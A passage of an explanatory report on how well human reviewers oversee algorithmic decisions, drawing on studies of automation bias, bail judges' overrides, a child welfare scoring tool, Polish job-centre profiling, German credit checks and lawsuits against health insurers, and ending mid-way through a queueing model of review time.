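A reviewer can catch more errors by overriding the algorithm more often, without getting any better at recognising them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate sensitivity from response bias using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they see.

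In the usual version of the theory, the apparent evidence of an error follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, further along the scale, for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the clerk this is −0.25 − (−2.05), or 1.80. If she becomes more or less suspicious while her sensitivity stays at 1.80, her two rates rise or fall together.

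| Clerk | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to override | 22% | 0.5% | 438 |
| As in the worked example | 40% | 2% | 490 |
| Quick to override | 70% | 10% | About 1,100 |

The clerk who catches the most errors leaves the office with more than twice as many errors as the algorithm made alone. The reluctant clerk leaves the fewest, and no other level of suspicion would do noticeably better. To get well below 438 errors, the office would have to improve the clerk's sensitivity, for instance by giving her better evidence.

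*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It recommends mixing true but surprising statements with the false ones and also scoring people on whether they accept the true ones. In a test for benefits reviewers, one such item might be a correct payment to a man who had three employers in a month. Tests also need enough planted errors to give a stable result. A perfect score would make the measure of sensitivity infinite, so a common correction adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total. With only five planted errors, this lowers a perfect score to 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent.

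Langer and colleagues apply the same approach to unfair outputs, but they point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A reviewer who thinks fairness means equal refusal rates for men and women will flag different cases from one who thinks it means ignoring sex. Until the office chooses a standard, it cannot measure either reviewer's detection rate.

### Why people miss errors

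One cause is automation bias, or undue deference to the machine, which researchers first identified in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

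When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience helped a good deal but didn't prevent the problem. Some of this deference may have been reasonable, because an unsure radiologist has some reason to listen to a system that has been right so far. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to what they believe is AI advice and can't be applied directly to hospitals.

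People also tend to start from a recommendation and adjust too little away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people from Spain to judge three criminal cases based on witness testimony. A fictitious AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in one case its rating contradicted the testimony. In that case, 66.2 per cent of the participants who gave their judgement before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the rating first.

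When the wrong rating was on the screen, only 25 of the 150 participants accepted it, and 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, although the testimony pointed in one direction. Wrong advice can therefore do harm even when nobody accepts it outright, because people compromise between the advice and the evidence.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous images, even though they knew the proportion in advance. A clerk looking for an algorithm's mistakes has a similar task, although the students were not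 checking an AI's work. In the benefits office, mistakes are half as common as cancerous images were in the experiment.

When Epping and colleagues took the majority view of seven students, the group missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did. If each person is more likely than not to miss something, a majority is even more likely to miss it. Three independent clerks who each caught 40 per cent of errors would catch only 35 per cent by majority vote. But they would hardly ever agree on a false override, so the office's total would fall from 490 errors to about 335. Real clerks who read the same score would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

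Less checking can also be a sensible response to a good algorithm. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend on a draft if she wants to minimise the total time that she and everyone else will lose. In one of his examples, she takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Correcting it costs ten minutes, while missing it costs 600 minutes of somebody's time later on. Checking is worth another minute only while that minute saves more than a minute on average. She should therefore stop at the point where errors slip through in this share of drafts:

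5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85 per cent

The algorithm's error rate doesn't appear in this calculation. If the benefits office had these costs and its algorithm's error rate fell from 5 to 2 per cent, an ideal reviewer would cut her checking from about nine minutes a file to about four, and roughly 85 errors per 10,000 claims would get through in both cases. Improving the algorithm would only save time until its error rate fell below 0.85 per cent, at which point she would stop checking.

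Lijo's reviewer never wrongly overrides the algorithm, and his result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors. The reviewer also has to know how often the algorithm is wrong. If she thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, up to ten times as many escape. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of several AI-written business briefs. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a false belief about accuracy can be enough to cause poor oversight.

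### How reviewers performed

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for human review, since offices often adopt an algorithm because they expect it to outperform their staff. But the overall average does not show whether people missed the AI's errors or changed its correct answers to wrong ones.

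Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They also received a predicted percentile rank from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their predictions were almost identical. A group of 108 participants had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it.

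Those who could change the prediction did so 63 per cent of the time, so they were not rubber-stamping. But their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly more than the 17.4 for those who could change nothing. It is more worrying that they changed the worst quarter of the predictions less often than the rest.

| Prediction received | Share that participants changed | Average change |
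|---|---|---|
| Off by less than 26 percentiles | 64% | 11.3 percentiles |
| Off by 26 percentiles or more | 60% | 9.6 percentiles |

Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake", but the task made this nearly unavoidable. Participants had the same nine facts as the model and never learned whether their earlier answers were right. If a student from a poor family with little interest in maths did brilliantly in the test, nothing in the profile would have revealed it. Participants who could adjust the predictions were nonetheless more confident in their answers, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. The experiment is good evidence about reviewers who, like these participants, see only what the algorithm sees, such as a clerk reading a summary on a screen, but a clerk who can telephone the claimant has a better chance of noticing errors.

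In other cases the reviewer does have the evidence in front of her. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system was 96 per cent accurate, then made it less accurate as the test went on. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

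The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. The formula for errors after review implies that they wrongly changed at least 9.5 per cent of the AI's correct answers in that block, and more if they caught any of its errors. In the later blocks they did better than the failing AI, so they caught some of its errors, but they did worse than physicians who had not yet seen its advice.

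Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Correcting a wrong answer is evidently easier than realising that the system is breaking down, even with ten wrong answers in a row. In the final block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the picture of a different heartbeat, which gave people a further clue. That mismatch makes the last result harder to interpret, because it may have confused people as well as warned them.

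A reviewer may know about a fault and still not correct for it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

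Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI to the same extent. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italians.

Participants picked the applicant the AI rated higher only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the gap was two grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants often overrode the AI, but no more often when it was discriminatory, even though this was the one fault the researchers had pointed out to them. In signal detection terms, they had a high false override rate and little sensitivity to discrimination.

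Money may explain part of this. The researchers paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it, which would be a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. In other experiments, people agreed more closely with a biased system. In a University of Washington study of hiring, people's choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

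### Judging before seeing the advice

If a recommendation anchors reviewers, hiding it until they have formed their own view should help, and several experiments support this. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues in which people were asked to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice did better than those who saw it first. In another, by Green and Chen, people's predictions about defendants awaiting trial were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's assessment and could then revise it. A researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that even physicians became more deferential when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

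The benefit of judging a case before seeing the AI's rating can disappear once reviewers see the rating. In the criminal cases that Agudo and colleagues used, 66.2 per cent of participants who judged first were right before they saw the AI's wrong rating. After they had seen it and could revise their answer, only 43.2 per cent were right. Among participants who saw the rating first, 34.2 per cent were right, and the difference between these last two figures was small enough to be due to chance.

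The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' trial did worse still. Half of them had to classify each heartbeat before seeing the AI's answer. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, 52 per cent of this group's final answers were correct, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The group's initial answers had not become less accurate as the AI deteriorated, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

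Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which they believed to be 96 per cent accurate. Judging first may have made this worse by repeatedly showing them that the AI disagreed with them. This explanation is tentative, since each group had only 24 people and the final block contained only ten recordings with mismatched pictures. Over all four blocks, judging first made no clear difference. The trial gives reason to doubt that judging first is a reliable safeguard, but it does not show that the practice is generally harmful.

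A reviewer's independent judgement does little good if she can quietly drop it. An office could keep both her answer and the algorithm's, and send the claim to a second official whenever they differ. It could also tell reviewers the algorithm's current error rate, so that a reviewer who repeatedly disagrees with the algorithm has some reason to suspect it.

### Explanations, confidence and training

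Explanations have done little to help people spot bad recommendations. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites two in which adding explanations or integrating the AI better into people's work did not change how much they relied on it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could see how much each characteristic, including gender, had contributed to an applicant's grade, but this did not make them more selective.

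Explanations can even increase deference, since a fluent explanation can also support a wrong answer. In the Columbia research, physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before making up their own minds.

Lijo's calculation suggests that making errors quicker to find would help reviewers more. If the reviewer in his example took two and a half minutes to find an error instead of five, the share of errors that went uncaught would halve, to 0.42 per cent. A screen showing the declared income next to the payslip it came from would probably help the benefits clerk more than a paragraph about why the model flagged a claim.

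Sterz and colleagues report that training reviewers and showing them how confident the system is in each output both appear to have inconsistent benefits across studies. They are more hopeful about conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system decides when the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, restricting the person's choice in this way makes the combined decisions more accurate. In the benefits office, a clerk would decide the claims for which both payment and refusal remain possible, but no clerk would see a claim for which the system gave a single, wrong answer.

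Such a method also spares people from checking everything, which they dislike. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers. Many tried to read every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, so it is uncertain whether their preferred approach would have worked better.

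The mammogram study showed that experience is no substitute for good design, but *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites evidence that junior doctors are the most easily misled by wrong AI alerts, although they also gain the most from correct ones. Their training therefore has to include examples of the system being wrong, so that they learn when to disagree with it.

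Epping and colleagues tested a way of supplying such examples on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for pay or prizes. One in five of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. These images were mixed with practice images, for which people learned the right answer immediately. People missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels when half of the practice images showed cancerous cells than when one in five did. They also missed fewer when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and a statistical correction to the combined answers improved the results further.

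A benefits office could copy this by slipping known errors into its clerks' queue. But practice on a queue full of errors may mostly make clerks more suspicious, not better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones. If it turned the clerk in the worked example into the one who is quick to override, she would correct about 150 more of the algorithm's errors each month and wrongly change 760 more of its correct decisions. That would be worthwhile only if each error she caught did at least five times as much harm as each one she added.

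## How officials use the power to overrule

In an experiment, researchers know which of the algorithm's outputs are wrong because they chose the cases. An office that decides real claims does not have this knowledge, but it can easily count how often its officials override the algorithm. This rate varies widely. In Poland's job centres, counsellors changed about one result in 170. Bail judges in one American city departed from their algorithm's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff declined to investigate about a third of the families that their software had marked for mandatory investigation.

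Override rates alone cannot establish whether officials are rubber-stamping, as the Polish figure suggests, or exercising independent judgement, as the Pennsylvanian one does. If the benefits office's algorithm made 500 mistakes, the official who overrode 200 of its recommendations could have left between 300 and 700 wrong decisions, depending on how many of her overrides corrected errors. Approving every recommendation would have left 500.

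Officials also override for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A judge may agree with the algorithm about which defendants are riskiest but think the city should detain fewer people. She will override many recommendations to detain because she accepts more risk than the algorithm's designers did. Her override rate reflects both that disagreement and any difference in skill.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

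To judge an override, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, but often they can see the outcome of only one of the two choices. Bail judges try to prevent defendants from missing court dates or committing new offences before their cases end. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so if a judge detains a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have turned up. The same problem arises in lending, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted.

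This gap makes strict judges look better than they should, since a judge who detained everyone would have no misconduct on her record. Researchers cannot simply fill it with the outcomes of released defendants who had the same risk score. Judges probably released those defendants because they looked safer in ways the score did not capture.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided the problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, using records from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in strictness will get the same result, so any difference reflects how well she predicts misconduct.

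They still had to estimate misconduct among people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. This was easier because the city's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three judges released 80, 90 and 95 per cent of defendants with low scores, and that 14, 16 and 17 per cent of those they released then committed misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every five-point increase in the release rate. Extending that line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18 per cent for all defendants with low scores.

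Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many score thresholds. Without the random assignment, their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on what they assumed about the detained defendants.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin have accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges keep discretion over how to use them (*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021). The bail study tests whether judges use such discretion well, based on 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

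On average, these overrides made decisions worse. At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

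The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates would not have identified them. The two groups also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was how they used facts the algorithm ignored, such as the details of the charge or a warning from a pretrial services officer.

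Angelova and colleagues checked this by training a second model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed their imitation, which suggests their additional information helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they considered seems only to have added noise.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to officers' warnings, which predicted a lot. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing that police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

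The study assumes that judges have only one aim, as the law in this city requires. A judge who released a riskier defendant so that the defendant could look after his children would therefore look like a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to serious misconduct or looked at groups of defendants separately, but could not test for every possible motive.

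The evidence on the better judges is also thin, since 10 per cent of 62 judges is about six people. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, calls it suggestive for this reason. Most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the six, so the city could not let only those six override the algorithm.

Overrides can also change who benefits from an algorithm. In Kentucky, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). In Virginia, judges often did not follow a risk tool that would have led to longer sentences for young people. They also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

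### Staff who noticed a broken score

The most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where staff decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or that the hotline will receive another call about the child. If the score for removal risk is 18 or higher, the screen labels an investigation mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

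A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where the database held another value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the others gave the researchers a set of known errors in a working system, which is rare outside a laboratory.

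Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

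The investigations mostly supported the staff's judgement. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low and to 15 per cent of the others. Nobody made the same check on families whom staff decided not to investigate, so the study has no comparable outcomes for them.

Staff were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label, close to the 66 per cent for all cases with the label. That may be reasonable caution, because overlooking a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges that found a different imbalance. The judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that human error had made too harsh, but were more likely to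 follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

The hotline and bail results are compatible because the two studies measured different abilities. The bail study tested whether judges could predict misconduct better than a properly working algorithm, while the hotline study tested whether staff could tell that an algorithm was working from bad data. The hotline study measured accuracy against the algorithm's own corrected score, so it does not show that staff would have improved on an algorithm that had no fault.

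Hotline staff also had better evidence than the bail judges. They had access to the call itself and could open the county's database, which still held the correct records. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it helped that hotline staff had time to look at the data and had learned the job before the tool existed. They could not test these explanations, and it is uncertain whether people who joined after the tool arrived would spot its mistakes as well.

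### Why Polish counsellors seldom changed the result

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people placed roughly a third of them in the lowest category, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal. Counsellors could change a person's category, and about half did so at least once. But they changed 0.58 per cent of results, according to early government figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

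Counsellors could accept a result without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it registered all changes. Counsellors had little time to justify an exception. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the system's abolition, reports that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision.

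Counsellors seem to have accepted the algorithm's results mainly because disagreeing took effort and carried risks. A very accurate algorithm might also have produced few overrides, but in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent said that the system needed to change. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

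Counsellors still had a lot of influence over the outcome that the override rate does not capture. The algorithm used 24 answers, and counsellors chose 16 of them from lists that the unemployed person could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options but did not include homelessness. Some counsellors recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Others made sure the person ended up in the lowest category whatever the score.

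A counsellor could change the result by choosing the inputs, without pressing the override button. This left no written reason to check, and it could hurt people as easily as help them. A rule that makes open disagreement difficult may therefore just move discretion to where it is harder to see. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use.

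### Exceptions at German banks

German banks treat exceptions as a normal part of lending. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders, about consumer loans of up to roughly €1 million. A rule-based system gives each application a green, yellow or red light. The front-desk adviser should generally approve a green application and reject a red one. A yellow light means the system cannot give a clear recommendation, so a risk analyst reviews the application and decides largely independently. Staff can also depart from a clear recommendation or process an unusual application by hand.

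One bank adviser described a man who accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to begin. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income. Another bank employee recalled arranging a loan manually for parents on parental leave. In both cases, a person understood something about the applicant's circumstances that the standard form could not record, and such knowledge can make an override useful.

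The same freedom also allows people to make decisions for weaker reasons. An adviser complained that the credit department sometimes turned down a sound customer because the bank had once lost money on another customer in the same industry. A financial researcher told the interviewers about a lender that would reject an application if an employee had a bad feeling about it, even when everything looked good on paper. The American judges similarly became stricter after hearing about somebody else's crime.

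The study has no data on how often staff overrode the system or whether the borrowers for whom they made exceptions repaid their loans, so it cannot show that the arrangement works. Several employees who used the software every day mistakenly called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An adviser who believes that the system has learned from thousands of past loans may hesitate to question a rule that her own managers chose.

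### Two American insurance cases

Two lawsuits against American health insurers involve different systems and different evidence, although people often cite them together as proof that doctors rubber-stamp an algorithm's refusals.

The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a California class action alleges that Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to pick out treatments that did not match preset criteria, and that its doctors then rejected the claims in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The news organisation ProPublica had earlier reported these numbers from documents. One medical director allegedly rejected 60,000 claims in one month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

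At an average of 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 refusals would have taken 100 hours of doctors' time. The doctors allegedly signed in batches, so they may not have looked at each file even briefly. If they did not open the files, they could not have assessed the patients' medical needs.

Cigna calls the ProPublica report misleading. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and says the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to whether a doctor reviewed the claims. Cigna has won a partial victory in court, but the case continues. In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence and had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a similar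 suit in Connecticut, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case say the company used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage in breach of its insurance contracts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The dispute concerns care after a hospital stay for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people. The best-known allegation is that patients who appealed a denial usually won. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the tool does not make coverage decisions, as Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports.

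Researchers who study appeals also see only some of the outcomes. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 18 of them win. Appeals have reversed 90 per cent of the contested refusals, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 1.8 to 99.8 per cent. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while very ill patients may be unable to. A high reversal rate does not show how many of the other 980 refusals were wrong, but it is a good reason to examine them.

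The court dismissed some claims against UnitedHealth but let the plaintiffs pursue those based on their contracts. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, including performance evaluations and pay records for medical directors and care coordinators, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those records could show whether the company rewarded staff for following the program. In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). Neither case has yet established what the insurers' doctors did.

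### What makes an override worth having

Five conditions largely explain when overrides help: time, authority, feedback on results, information that the algorithm lacks, and no penalty for disagreeing. Other factors probably matter too. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on content moderation, identifies 14 factors that influence whether people are meaningfully involved in automated decisions. It also treats human expertise as essential in designing and training these systems, as well as in deciding cases. Mahlow also worked on the German credit study, so the review and that study are not fully independent. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the influences on Polish counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Both papers suggest that an office should not expect to fix poor oversight by changing only one thing.

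Additional information seems to matter most. The hotline staff and the German advisers could see facts that were not included in the score. But most of the bail judges had such facts too and used them badly, so an office needs to find out which facts are useful and train its staff to look for them. Angelova and colleagues suggest, for example, that judges might do better if they considered a defendant's financial resources when setting bail.

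The Polish interviews show that information is of little use to officials without time to consider it. Formal authority is easier to provide. Polish counsellors, American judges and German risk analysts all had it, but they used it so differently that a written power to override is weak evidence that officials will use it well. The German arrangement has the advantage that a yellow light gives the analyst no clear recommendation to approve, so she has to make her own decision.

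Feedback could help officials learn which of their overrides are sensible, but everyday experience gives them only part of it. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a violent crime, but never finds out that a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. An office could give its officials regular figures on the outcomes of their overrides so that they don't have to rely on their memory of the worst cases. These figures would still omit outcomes that nobody can observe, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. A lender could fill part of that gap by approving a small random sample of the loans it would normally refuse, if it could afford the losses.

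Penalties for disagreement can be subtle. The German researchers note that an employee whose bonus depends on the amount she lends may take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Following an algorithm can also protect an official from blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear from a decision that turns out badly if they followed a recommendation.

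Public scrutiny does not necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

Officials can still make good overrides when overruling takes some effort. Hotline staff skipped a third of the supposedly mandatory investigations even though each exception needed a supervisor's approval. Asking officials for their reasons also lets an office learn from overrides later. The trouble in Poland was that officials had to explain themselves only when they disagreed with the algorithm. An office could correct this imbalance by also asking them to justify a random sample of the recommendations they accept.

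## Why more review can achieve less

Reviewers need time to find errors, and the more claims they have to review, the less time they have for each one. Suppose the benefits office employs five reviewers who each spend 120 hours a month on files. Together they have 36,000 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per claim if they review all 10,000 of the month's claims.

Suppose also that a reviewer's detection rate, *d*, depends on the number of minutes, *t*, she spends on a file:

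*d*(*t*) = 0.8(1 − e^(−*t*/6))

She then catches 12 per cent of errors in one minute, 51 per cent in six and 69 per cent in twelve. She finds fewer additional errors with each extra minute. She never catches more than 80 per cent, because some errors leave no trace in the file. Her false override rate stays at 2 per cent however long she takes.

This curve is assumed, not measured. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) also assume this shape in their model of people checking AI's work. The table uses the curve to compare several ways of spending the 36,000 minutes.

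| Claims reviewed | Minutes each | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 3.6 | 180 | 190 | 510 |
| 6,000 chosen at random | 6 | 152 | 114 | 462 |
| 3,000 chosen at random | 12 | 104 | 57 | 453 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36 | 40 | 19 | 479 |
| 3,000 that contain 300 of the 500 errors | 12 | 208 | 54 | 346 |

With the same staff working the same hours, reviewing every claim leaves the office with ten more errors than reviewing none. Reviewing 3,000 random claims properly leaves 47 fewer errors than no review, and reviewing 3,000 well-chosen ones leaves about 150 fewer. If the office chooses claims at random, it ends up with the fewest errors by reviewing about 3,750. Above roughly 9,300, the reviewers add more errors than they remove.

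Growth in the number of claims has the same effect. If claims doubled to 20,000 and the office's reviewers still checked them all, they would have 1.8 minutes for each. They would correct about 207 of the algorithm's 1,000 errors and add 380 of their own.

These results depend heavily on the false override rate. If reviewers never changed a correct decision, a quick look at all 10,000 claims would be better than reviewing any random selection, because it would correct the most errors. A hurried reviewer might also approve nearly everything, which would make quick review useless but not harmful. The curve also overstates the benefit of quick review because it assumes that reviewers can find errors from the first second, when they must first open the file and read it.

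Evidence from patent offices suggests that the time available for each review matters. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a study of examiners whose promotions reduced their hours per application. They then searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity.

### How long cases wait

Reviewing 3,000 claims for 12 minutes each takes all 36,000 minutes. Reviewers can do this only if they always have a file ready, but claims arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. A reviewer who has no files on Monday morning loses that time and cannot use it on Thursday.

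Queueing theory shows how much this matters. Suppose λ cases arrive in an average hour and one reviewer can handle μ. If cases arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), then:

mean wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

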